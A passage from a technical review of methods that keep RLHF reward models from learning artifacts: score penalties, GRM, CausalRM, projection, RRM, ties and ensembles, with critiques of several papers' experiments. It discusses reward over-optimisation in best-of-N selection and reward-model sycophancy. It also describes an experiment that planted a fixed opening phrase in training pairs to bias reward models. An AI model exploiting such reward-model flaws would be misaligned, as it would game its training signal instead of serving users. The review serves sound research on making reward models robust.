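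The hinge loss stops pushing a pair's scores apart once their margin reaches a target, so it should help if overgrown margins are the problem. It beat the plain loss in five of 16 comparisons, all five with Llama models. Hong and colleagues cite these wins as support for their account, but the average effect was slightly negative, and for the larger Qwen model the hinge lowered mutual-disjoint accuracy by 0.9 points. They don't report the target margin. A target too high for most pairs to reach would barely limit the scores, while a very low one would discard useful training signal, so the hinge might still help with a better target.

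The loss that widens margins did worse than plain Bradley-Terry in all 16 comparisons, as Hong and colleagues predicted. This is the most consistent result in their favour. But the loss also pushes the score of every chosen response above zero and that of every rejected one below it, which could also explain the result. The researchers drew each training pair at random from four responses, so a middling answer counts as chosen or rejected depending on the answer it was paired with. Requiring a positive score in one case and a negative score in the other amounts to adding label noise. That would lower accuracy on familiar data too, and in-domain accuracy did fall by 0.9 points. Only the additional 0.6 points lost on responses from new models look like overfitting.

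Normalising the margin, by dividing it by the size of the scores, produced the worst reward model in every comparison. In-domain accuracy also fell by 2.8 points, so the main problem was that these models learned less. The published formula has no temperature setting, so the model cannot assign a probability above 80% to a choice, however clear-cut. Hong and colleagues conclude that the hidden-state norm carries information a reward model needs. To support that conclusion, they would have to try several temperatures, because a temperature below 1 would raise the 80% limit.

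Normalisation can also act on the training signal and leave the scores alone. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, start from the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the output weights, whose size is

$$\sigma(-\Delta)\,\lVert h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\rVert$$

The first factor measures how wrong the model is about the pair. The second is the distance between the two hidden states, which does not depend on the error. Two pairs with the same margin can therefore change the model by very different amounts. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by margin, the gradients within each group grew with distance. Pairs that differ in one decisive detail, such as a bug in otherwise identical code, produce the weakest updates.

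Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance between paired responses' hidden states, divided by that pair's own distance. The scores can still take any value. They tested it with two base models and two corpora of 80,000 pairs, and report consistent improvements, including more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench. These results don't show how NormBT performs on responses from new models. There is some reason to expect a benefit there, because two answers in very different styles probably have distant hidden states, and the plain loss would then give extra weight to the pairs in which style stands out. Running NormBT on the four test sets would check this.

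### A zero-centring penalty that lowered scores

Zhang and colleagues tested the pair-sum penalty while looking for the best recipe for BaseReward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, on about 200,000 preference pairs and varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1. Performance on various benchmark metrics fell as the weight rose, so they left the penalty out of their default configuration.

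The paper presents this result only as curves, without a table of values or a spread over seeds, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length, a common correction for length bias, didn't help either. Replacing the usual linear output layer with a two-layer network raised overall accuracy on VL-Reward Bench, a benchmark of answers about images, from 71.2% to 76.5%.

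This result doesn't directly contradict the one from Hong and colleagues, because the penalties differ in form and strength. A pair with scores of 2 and 0 has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.127. At a weight of 0.1, the pair-sum penalty adds 0.4, so shifting both scores towards zero reduces the total loss more than separating them does. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty adds 0.004. A fall in accuracy at the top of the range Zhang and colleagues tried is therefore easy to explain, and is weak evidence about weights a hundred times smaller.

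The pair-sum penalty can also conflict with the ranking, which it is meant to preserve. Suppose a corpus has three answers, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, and the ranking is split into pairs. The penalty is zero for the pair (A, B) when $r_A + r_B = 0$ and for (B, C) when $r_B + r_C = 0$. Both can hold only if $r_A = r_C$, so the penalty pulls the best and worst answers towards the same score. This conflict can arise within a prompt in any corpus that splits rankings into several pairs, as InstructGPT's did, but not in a corpus with one pair per prompt, like the one Hong and colleagues built. Whether it contributed to the BaseReward result is unknown.

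The experiments also used different tests. Zhang and colleagues used standard benchmarks, which mix new prompts, new response models and new tasks. A penalty could help with one of these and hurt with another, and a benchmark average wouldn't show the difference.

### Reward models trained on web text

The third experiment used no human preferences. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to match continuations to texts, using mathematics pages from the web.

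They joined the documents into one long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 512 tokens of each chunk are the prefix, which serves as the prompt, and the remaining 1,024 are the continuation, which serves as the response. In a batch of 32 chunks, the reward model scores every continuation against every prefix. The true continuation counts as chosen, and the 31 others count as rejected. The loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss averaged over all of these comparisons:

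$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i} -\log\sigma\big(r(p_i,y_i) - r(p_i,y_j)\big)$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $p_i$ a prefix and $y_i$ its true continuation. A batch of 32 yields 992 comparisons. The whole training budget of 11 million tokens comes to about 7,200 chunks, or 224 batches.

Fan and colleagues add a "centring" term to this, weighted by 0.01, which is the square of the chosen score plus the average square of the rejected scores. They credit the term to *Helping or Herding?*, the ensemble study that uses the pair-sum penalty. But their term squares each score separately, which makes it a form of the mean-square penalty, so it limits margins and the pair-sum penalty does not. For a centred pair, the weight of 0.01 is equivalent to a mean-square weight of 0.02, which stops the margin near 3.4. They report margins of around 4 on validation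 data, and a much wider range without the term.

### Which artifacts this setup invites

No feature of the response alone, whether length, tone or formatting, can lower the loss here, which rules out many of the artifacts in preference corpora. Each continuation is the chosen one once and a rejected one 31 times. For any two chunks in a batch, the scorer should prefer the continuation that belongs to the prefix it is given. A scorer that ignores the prefix ranks the two continuations in the same order both times, so it is right exactly once. Its accuracy is 50%, and its average loss can't fall below 0.69, the loss from a coin toss. In preference corpora, by contrast, a scorer can do well without the prompt.

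The remaining features match a prefix to its continuation without requiring any understanding of the mathematics. The obvious one is topic. Fan and colleagues print a sample document that contains a word problem about the height of a room, followed by ten similar problems, most of them about cuboids. A scorer that counts shared words would easily pair its two halves. Another sample is a forum thread about Fermat's principle in which the same user names and September 2019 dates recur across comments. Mathematical notation, page layout and the phrasing of a particular website can also show which continuation belongs to a prefix.

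Fan and colleagues argue that the rejected continuations are hard to rule out by topic or style, since chunks in the same batch often come from the same source text. As evidence, they compare two ways of cutting the text. Allowing cuts in the middle of a sentence raised the average score on RewardBench 2, the benchmark's harder second version, by up to 7.7 points over the untrained reward model, compared with 0.8 points when they cut only between sentences. Their explanation is that cutting only between sentences meant discarding many passages, which left batches of unrelated text that the model could tell apart too easily.

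This is plausible, but cutting mid-sentence also adds a new cue, because the true continuation completes the sentence grammatically and most others don't. Removing the first sentence or so of every continuation while leaving the batches unchanged would separate the two explanations.

Joining documents into a stream also makes some labels arbitrary. When a document ends near the 512th token of a chunk, the "true" continuation comes from a different page and is unrelated to the prefix, so the model can only fit the label by memorising it.

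A word-overlap scorer would show how much of the task can be done without mathematics. It would rank continuations by how many rare words each shares with the prefix. If it gets 90% of the 992 comparisons right, most of the training signal is about topic. Repeating the test with user names and dates removed, and again with only continuations from the same page, would show which cues account for its accuracy.

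Every continuation in the corpus is 1,024 tokens long, so training doesn't reward a preference for long answers, but it also doesn't penalise one that the reward model may have inherited from its base model.

### With and without the centring term

Fan and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B with and without the penalty term. The table gives the highest gain over the untrained reward model, in percentage points. The first four columns cover RewardBench 2, and the last covers choosing among sampled answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

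| | Maths | Safety | Other subsets | Average | Best-of-N, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without centring | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| With centring | +16.4 | +5.7 | +7.4 | +7.7 | +5.4 |

The run without centring has the higher gain in all three groups but the lower average. This can happen because each figure is the peak over the whole training run, and without centring the model peaked in mathematics and in other subjects at different times. An engineer has to choose one checkpoint, so the average is more relevant, and the centring term raises it by 1.3 points. However, picking the peak on the benchmark itself overstates the gains of both runs.

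The 1.3 points are small compared with the effects of other choices in the same study. Increasing the batch size from 8 to 32 raised the peak gain from 1.0 to 7.7 points, and replacing one mathematics corpus with another raised it from 5.3 to 7.7. The 1.3 points are also small compared with chance differences between models before training. Five untrained reward models with different random output layers averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, with a 95% interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. Measuring gains from a shared starting point removes some of this variation, but no repeated runs show how much remains after training.

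In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to each problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Fan and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With centring, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose with N and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small N and then fell below that of answers picked at random.

The two reward models must order the answers differently, particularly at the upper end of the scale, because shrinking all the scores by a constant factor would leave the same answer on top. Fan and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces spurious high scores. The larger N is, the more likely it is that one of the answers has an undeserved high score, and best-of-N will choose that answer. This result is the clearest sign in the three studies that a penalty on the size of scores can change how a reward model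 ranks answers.

However, this is only one comparison on one set of problems. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 questions, so each accuracy has a sampling error of around one percentage point. The paper also reports the centred gain inconsistently, as 5.2 in the text and 5.4 in the table. The problems come from the same subject that the reward models were trained on.

According to the paper's method section, limiting the range of scores reduces overfitting to artifacts of the corpus and makes the model more robust to new prompts and new continuations. The experiments don't test this directly, because RewardBench 2 and GSM8K differ from web pages in their prompts, the source of their responses and the task all at once. Training only on mathematics pages improved results on safety questions, which shows that something useful carries over, but the run without centring improved just as much on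 those questions.

A four-way test would also be possible for web text. Holding out whole websites would provide new prefixes, and having several language models continue both the familiar and the new prefixes would provide new kinds of continuation. The rejected continuation should be on the same topic and contain a mathematical error, so that matching words does not help.

### How large the effect is, and when it appears

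The three experiments used different penalties at very different strengths:

| Study | Penalty | Weight | Margin limit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Batch mean or mean square | 0.001 | None or 5.8 | 0 to +1.2 points on the disjoint sets |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pair sum | Up to 0.1 | None | Fell as the weight rose |
| Fan and colleagues | Chosen square plus average rejected square | 0.01 | 3.4 | +1.3 points on RewardBench 2, +2.6 in best-of-N |

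On fixed response pairs, a weak penalty seems to add between zero and about one point. That gain is a fraction of what a larger base model adds, and far smaller than the drop when responses come from new models. Only the web-text study tested a penalty that definitely limits margins, and it has no repeated runs. None of the studies shows that a penalty removes a known artifact, because none measured the reward model's preference for a particular feature before and after applying the penalty.

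The penalty may have a larger effect where labels are noisy, because limiting margins should matter more when the model would otherwise become confident about arbitrary labels. Many of the web-text labels are close to arbitrary, whereas ArmoRM, which labelled the pairs for Hong and colleagues, always gives the same text the same score. This is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways. Randomly flipping 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback labels and retraining with and without the penalty would test it.

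The penalty may also matter more when responses are selected for high scores. A few scores that are far too high barely change pair accuracy, because it counts every pair equally, but best-of-N depends on exactly those scores. Hong and colleagues already have the data to test this. Three of their test sets contain no more than four responses per prompt, but one could pool all eight responses to each of the 12,800 held-out prompts, four from the old models and four from the new, and count how often the reward model and ArmoRM give the same response the highest score. If the penalised models lead by more on that count than on pair accuracy, the penalty is mainly correcting extreme scores.

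Anyone who wants to use a penalty can start with the mean-square formula at a weight between 0.001 and 0.01, and train several seeds with it and several without. The penalty is worth keeping if the gain on responses from held-out models is larger than the spread between seeds.

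## Regularisers that act on representations, data or several models

A score penalty narrows wide margins whether they come from an artifact or from a good reason for a preference. To separate the two, a method needs extra information about which features are artifacts. An engineer can supply it as a list of suspected shortcuts or as edited responses. It can also come from reusing the corpus's responses under the wrong prompts, or from disagreement between several reward models. GRM and CausalRM, two of the methods below, have no such source of information, and it is harder to say why they work.

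### Keeping the text-generation loss

The new output layer of a reward model starts with random weights, and early in training the gradients that reach the rest of the network pass through them. This can distort features the network learned from its original text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the language model's old output layer next to the new one. Both layers read the same hidden states, and the loss combines two terms:

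$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

They call the method GRM, for generalizable reward model. Of the three text-generation losses they tried, the simplest was also the most stable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the old output layer assigns to the chosen response. Its logarithm is never positive, so the slope of this loss with respect to $\beta\log\pi$ always lies between −1 and −0.5. The term therefore works much like ordinary language-model training on the chosen responses.

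The derivation behind GRM starts from a reward model trained against an adversarial policy and ties the reward to the language model through the formula for the optimal policy. The implemented version drops that tie and gives the two output layers separate weights, so the derivation motivates the method but provides no guarantee for it.

The table gives pair accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chat responses.

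| Method | Held-out, 400K | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | Held-out, 40K | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Frozen network, new head | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

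GRM gained more on the two new datasets than on held-out pairs from the training corpus. When trained on 40,000 pairs, it was more accurate on both new datasets than the plain model trained on 400,000. Freezing the network gave the lowest accuracy in every column, so the pretrained features have to change for this task. Label smoothing beat the plain loss in only one of the six columns.

The new datasets differ from the training corpus in prompts, responses and raters at once, so these gains don't show which artifacts GRM relies on less. GRM could even rely more on some artifacts, such as the style of the chosen responses. Its text-generation loss trains the network to write like those responses. If a single language model wrote most of them, the hidden states have to encode that model's style, and the new output layer can use it. A method that keeps the features close to the base model's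 may also preserve biases like those Christian and colleagues traced to Llama and Gemma.

### Penalising shortcuts on a list

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* starts from a list of suspected shortcuts. The paper calls its method PRISM, which is also the name of the unrelated preference corpus that Verhoeven and colleagues used, so "the kernel method" is a safer name. Its features include the length of a response, its lexical diversity (the share of distinct words), and ratings by GPT-4o of how sycophantic, creative and helpful it is. For each pair, the loss is

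$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{Corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2, \qquad K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\Phi_j(y_c)-\Phi_j(y_r)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the value of the $j$-th feature, $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls off, and the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one. The method computes the correlations over a whole batch.

The kernel $K$ measures how alike two responses are on the listed features. It is 1 if they match on all of them and close to 0 if they are far apart. Since $K$ depends on the texts, not the scores, it can't directly penalise a reward model for using a shortcut. Subtracting it requires a slightly wider margin for matched pairs, where the listed shortcuts can't explain the choice. This gives those pairs more weight in training. The paper never sets $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, which limits the extra weight to about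 10%.

The correlation term does act on the scores, but it can miss a bias towards a feature such as length, because the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores affects a correlation computed across prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words and another has answers of 300 and 400 words. If the scores are −0.25 and 0.75 for the first prompt and −0.75 and 0.25 for the second, the correlation between score and length is exactly zero, even though the longer answer scores one point higher in both pairs. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and features before computing the correlation would fix this.

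Fein and colleagues make a related criticism of existing corrections for length. Removing a correlation pooled over all prompts may not help in best-of-N selection, which only compares answers to the same prompt. The same concern applies to the main evidence that the kernel method works, which is that its scores have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench.

The list is also questionable. Raters presumably want helpful answers, so penalising the correlation between the score and GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness works against the purpose of the reward model.

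On RewardBench, the kernel method scored 87.8 with Llama-3 8B, and a plain Bradley-Terry model with the same base scored 84.7. GRM, which needs no list of shortcuts, scored 87.0. It therefore achieved about three quarters of the kernel method's gain over Bradley-Terry, which suggests that most of the gain doesn't depend on the list. Each method was run only once, so the 0.8 points between GRM and the kernel method could also be noise. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the kernel method's accuracy was 46.9%, which is below chance, so something systematic still favoured the wrong answer.

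A list can't cover artifacts nobody has thought of, such as the redundant spacing that an automated search found in Skywork-V2-8B. Preferences for a particular language model's style are also hard to list, because no simple count measures them.

### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to isolate artifacts without a list. Their method, CausalRM, maps the hidden state to two shorter vectors, a "causal" one with 128 entries and a "non-causal" one with 512, and computes the score from the causal vector alone. Additional terms in the loss shape the split:

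- An information penalty on each vector limits how much it can carry about the hidden state.
- A reconstruction term rewards the network if the two vectors together are enough to recover the hidden state.
- An adversarial term discourages the non-causal vector from predicting the rater's choice. A small extra layer learns to make that prediction, and the rest of the network receives its gradient with the sign reversed, so it learns to make the prediction fail.

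Nothing in this loss identifies a feature as causal. In a corpus where raters usually chose the longer answer, length predicts the choice, so the adversarial term pushes length out of the non-causal vector. The reconstruction term then encourages the model to store length in the causal vector, where it can affect the score. Only the information penalty on the causal vector discourages this.

The paper proves that a network can recover the causal factors under certain conditions. One condition is that the data come from several environments in which the spurious factors vary while the relation between the causal factors and the reward stays the same. In the experiments, each reward model was trained on a single preference dataset, and the loss has no term that compares environments, so the theorem doesn't explain the results.

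CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted artifact, modelled on work in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). Yang, Yang and colleagues first trained the base model to open its answers with the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", so the reward models started out biased towards it. They then added the phrase to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue corpus. In the test pairs, they added it to 30% of both chosen and rejected responses, which made it useless as a cue.

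| Reward model | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase planted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| One vector with an information penalty (InfoRM) | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

In the training data, when exactly one response had the phrase, that response was chosen 94% of the time. If the phrase was added to each test response independently, exactly one response has it in 42% of the test pairs. A model that always follows the phrase in those pairs, and is right 70.6% of the time otherwise, would be about 62% accurate. The plain model did slightly worse than that, so it must have followed the phrase almost every time. CausalRM's accuracy fell by less than a fifth of what the same calculation predicts for it.

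The ablations leave the reason for this unclear. If the information penalty on the causal vector kept the phrase out of the score, removing that penalty should have lowered performance a lot. On the corpus's own test split, removing it lowered performance by only 0.5 points, compared with 6.7 for removing the penalty on the non-causal vector and 3.3 for removing the adversarial term. On other dialogue datasets, removing the penalty on the causal vector lowered performance by 4.1 points.

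A reward model can become insensitive to artifacts by becoming insensitive to everything, so it is useful that Yang, Yang and colleagues also tested whether CausalRM's score still responds to errors. They took correct mathematical solutions and changed only the final answer to a wrong one. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the plain model. On mathematics datasets other than the training source, CausalRM's accuracy was 85.6% and the plain model's was 83.0%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points over three runs. CausalRM took 6.5 hours to train, compared with 6.2 for the plain model.

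A fixed opening phrase is an easy artifact to isolate because it is the same every time and unrelated to the content. A language model's style is harder to isolate because it runs through the whole text. If that model also wrote most of the better answers in the corpus, its style predicts choices about as well as quality does, and CausalRM has no information to separate the two.

### Removing one direction from the hidden state

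Projection can correct a reward model after training. Fein and colleagues collected the final hidden states for two sets of responses that differ in one feature, such as verbose and concise versions of the same correct answers. They subtracted one set's average from the other's and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$, which they then removed from every hidden state:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

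With a linear output layer $W$, the new score is

$$W^\top h' = \big(W - \alpha\,(W^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h$$

The correction is therefore a single change to the output weights and adds no computation to scoring. With $\alpha = 1$, the average scores of the two sets used to build the direction are equal by construction, so the correction can only be tested on other data.

Fein and colleagues built a length direction from grade-school mathematics answers and applied it to the much more varied responses of RewardBench 2. In DeBERTa, the older reward model that favoured wordy answers, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised wordiness, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. The same procedure thus corrected opposite biases, which a fixed length penalty could not do.

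The length direction also helped when reward models chose among 64 answers to the same question. On mathematics problems, the average absolute correlation between score and length within a question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The experiment on open-ended prompts used a new direction built from 293 prompts of the same kind.

Projection also reduced a bias against expressions of uncertainty. Before projection, opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Projection clearly reduced position bias, in which an answer's place in a list affects its score, in three of the five reward models.

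The strength $\alpha$ needs tuning for each model. In a test of whether reward models prefer high stated confidence when the answer is correct, full projection raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for another, which had started out better calibrated. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, but their statistical test only rules out a loss of five points or more.

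Projection did not work well against reward models' tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The five reward models then preferred the wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. Projection couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other losses. The hidden state apparently represents both kinds of agreement in much the same direction, so removing one also removes the other.

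They also class sensitivity to a language model's style as too complex for a linear correction. They measured it by correlating the reward model's score with how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. Leaving this sensitivity uncorrected is a serious gap, because the style of familiar response models is the leading suspected cause of the accuracy that Hong and colleagues' reward models lost on new ones.

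### Building pairs from other prompts

*RRM* (robust reward model) changes the training data, not the network. It separates two causes of a rater's choice: how well the response answers its prompt, and artifacts of the response alone, such as length, bold type or a stock opening. In an ordinary corpus, both responses in every pair are to the same prompt, so a model can learn the artifacts without using the prompt.

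For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Borrow the chosen and rejected responses of two other randomly selected prompts. Together with the prompt's own two responses, this makes six.
2. Keep the original pair with its original label.
3. Pair each of the prompt's own responses with each of the four borrowed ones, and mark the prompt's own response as chosen. This gives eight pairs.
4. Pair the borrowed responses with one another and label all six pairs as ties.

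In the eight pairs from step 3, as in Fan and colleagues' web-text training, each response wins under its own prompt and loses under another, so a scorer that uses only the response gains no advantage. The ties also penalise such a scorer directly, because one that gives a bonus for bold type will give different scores to two borrowed responses that should score equally.

Suppose someone adds a fixed opening phrase to 10% of chosen responses and to no rejected ones. On the original pairs, a scorer whose only feature is this phrase can keep lowering its loss by raising the phrase's bonus indefinitely, because the phrase appears only in winning responses. With the 14 extra pairs for each original, the bonus that minimises the loss is only 0.14. If the phrase is in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses, as in the CausalRM test, the extra pairs reduce that bonus from 2.77 to 0.15.

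Most of the lasting effect comes from the ties, because a reward model soon learns to recognise off-topic answers. The pairs from step 3 then have wide margins and barely affect training. If only the original pairs and the ties still matter, the best bonus is about 0.30 at either set of rates.

These figures are based on the assumption that the phrase earns the same bonus everywhere. A neural network could instead learn to score on-topic responses above off-topic ones and give the phrase a bonus only in on-topic responses. This rule satisfies every extra pair, because on-topic responses beat borrowed ones and borrowed ones tie with each other, but the phrase still decides the original pairs. It is therefore a counterexample to Liu and colleagues' proposition that training on the extra pairs leaves no causal effect of the artifact on the preference. The method makes response-only shortcuts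 less useful for fitting the training data and may steer training away from them, but it can't rule them out.

The extra pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15% with Gemma-2-9b-it as the base model. The reward model in this experiment takes both responses as input together and predicts which one is preferred. The gain may differ for a model that scores each response separately.

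The labels also depend on the assumption that even a rejected response suits its own prompt better than one borrowed from another prompt. This can fail in safety data. If the rejected response gives dangerous instructions, a borrowed refusal may well be the better answer, and the extra pair then trains the reward model to prefer the dangerous response. Filtering out borrowed refusals would avoid most of these cases.

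The method does not remove artifacts that depend on the prompt. A sycophantic answer, for example, agrees with what a particular user said, so when paired with another prompt it is just off topic. The same is true of an answer that repeats the user's question or copies words from it. The extra pairs may even encourage copying, because the reward model can easily use shared words to tell a prompt's own responses from those borrowed from other prompts.

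### Training on ties

Ties don't have to come from unrelated prompts. Raters may judge two answers equally good, or an engineer may edit a response in a way that shouldn't affect its quality. For a Bradley-Terry model, the natural loss on a tie counts it as half a win for each side:

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \text{slope} = \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12$$

This is label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, applied only to selected pairs. The loss is lowest when the two scores in a pair are equal, and it pushes them together more strongly the further apart they are.

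Adding ties can reduce a shortcut that more data of the same kind would leave in place. In the earlier example, where raters chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, the best bonus for length was 0.85. Collecting ten times as many pairs from the same source leaves both numbers unchanged. If the engineer instead adds one tie for every ordinary pair, with the same difference in length, the longer answer effectively wins 60% of the time and the best bonus falls to 0.41. With four ties per ordinary pair, it falls to 0.16.

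The word counter is an extreme case because length is the only feature it can use. With more data, a real reward model may learn to judge content better and rely less on length. *RRM* identifies a case in which more data from the same source can't help. If quality and the artifact are perfectly correlated in that source, a model that rewards quality and one that rewards the artifact fit every pair equally well, so pairs that separate the two have to come from another source.

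A tie only helps if the two responses differ in the artifact. Two equally good answers of the same length provide no evidence about length. Raters who are swayed by length will rarely call a long and a short answer equal, and the ties they do report may hide the bias, as when a long, weaker answer ties with a short, better one. Edited ties avoid this problem but, like training on edited pairs, require someone to name the artifact first.

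### Combining several reward models

An ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores, usually by taking the average or the lowest. If each model's error consists of a shared part with variance $s^2$ and an independent part with variance $d^2$, the error of an average over $K$ models has variance

$$s^2 + \frac{d^2}{K}$$

If half the variance in the models' errors is shared and half is independent, averaging three models reduces the variance by a third. Averaging more models can at most halve it, because the shared part remains. When all the models train on the same pairs, an artifact of the corpus belongs to the shared part. For example, if every model adds 0.85 points for an extra hundred words, their average and their minimum also rise by 0.85 points.

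*Helping or Herding?* reaches the same conclusion from experiments. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, because their members had errors in common.

In the comparison by Yang, Ding and colleagues, an ensemble of three models beat a single plain model by 0.7 to 3.4 points in every column of the table above. It scored lower than GRM in every column except MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs, where it led by 73.7% to 73.4%. The ensemble takes about three times as much compute as a single model to train and to score responses.

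Ensemble members that differ only in random seed share a corpus and a base model. Christian and colleagues' results suggest using base models from different families, since members built on Llama and Gemma can inherit different preferences. Training the members on corpora with responses from different models would similarly allow their preferences for generator style to differ. The members' scores need a common zero point and scale before they are combined.

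Engineers sometimes use disagreement between ensemble members as a warning that a response is unfamiliar, but disagreement can reveal only errors that the members make independently. When a response exploits an artifact that all the members have learned, they may give it similar scores that are all wrong.

### Predicting ratings along with preferences

Some corpora include ratings of attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Joint training adds an output for each rating to the same network:

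$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_k \big(\hat a_k(x,y) - a_k\big)^2$$

where $a_k$ is the rating of attribute $k$ and $\hat a_k$ the network's prediction of it. If a long, correct answer beat a short, wrong one, either length or correctness could explain the choice. A correctness rating for each response adds the missing information, especially if the corpus also has long answers that are wrong.

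The regression term encourages the hidden states to represent correctness, but the preference output doesn't have to use it and can still rely on length, which the same hidden states also represent. Using a weighted sum of the predicted ratings as the final score would give the engineer more control, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Ratings can also contain the bias they are meant to correct. Most of ArmoRM's ratings, for example, correlated strongly with verbosity. If raters scored longer answers higher on both helpfulness and correctness, joint training would teach the model the same bias through each rating.

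UltraFeedback already includes several attribute ratings, so an experiment would need no new labels. One could train the same base model with and without the regression term on the 51,200 pairs from the four-way split, then compare accuracy on responses from new models. The run with the regression term uses more labels per response, so a fair comparison would give the other run extra preference pairs derived from the same ratings.

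### Choosing by the suspected artifact

| Method | What must be known in advance | Extra cost | Artifacts it can reduce | An artifact it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-generation loss (GRM) | Nothing | A second output layer | Possibly those learned by distorting pretrained features | A style common to the chosen responses |
| Kernel method | A list of measurable features | Feature ratings for every response | Those on the list | Redundant spacing, if nobody listed it |
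| Causal split (CausalRM) | Nothing, though its theory assumes several environments | About 5% more training time | A planted phrase, length | A style that predicts choices as well as quality does |
| Projection | The feature, with contrasting examples | No retraining | Length, uncertainty, sometimes position | Agreement with the user, generator style |
| Pairs from other prompts (RRM) | Nothing | Up to 14 extra pairs per original | Those visible in the response alone | Sycophancy |
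| Ties | Which responses are equally good | Rater time or editing | Those that differ within the ties | A bias that the raters share |
| Ensemble | Nothing | One full model per member | Those that differ between members | Any artifact that all members learn |
| Joint regression | Attributes worth rating | Ratings for every response | Those that the ratings separate from quality | Length, if it also raises the ratings |

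## What a gain on a reward-model benchmark shows

Developers usually support a claim of robustness with a higher score on a public benchmark, as they did for several of the methods in the last section. A higher score can mean that the reward model judges answers better, but it can also mean that the model learned artifacts in training that also appear in the benchmark, or that it trained on some of the benchmark's prompts. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how the benchmark's pairs were built.

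### How three benchmarks build their pairs

*RewardBench* (2024) set the common format, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response and the reward model should score the chosen one higher. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of the 2,985 pairs in *RewardBench* come from existing chat evaluations, and its authors checked the labels on these by hand. Other pairs contrast working code with buggy code, include answers designed to mislead a judge, or test whether the reward model prefers a refusal only when refusing is right.

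In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) criticise the common shortcut of building reward-model benchmarks by taking the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then do well by recognising the strong model's style.

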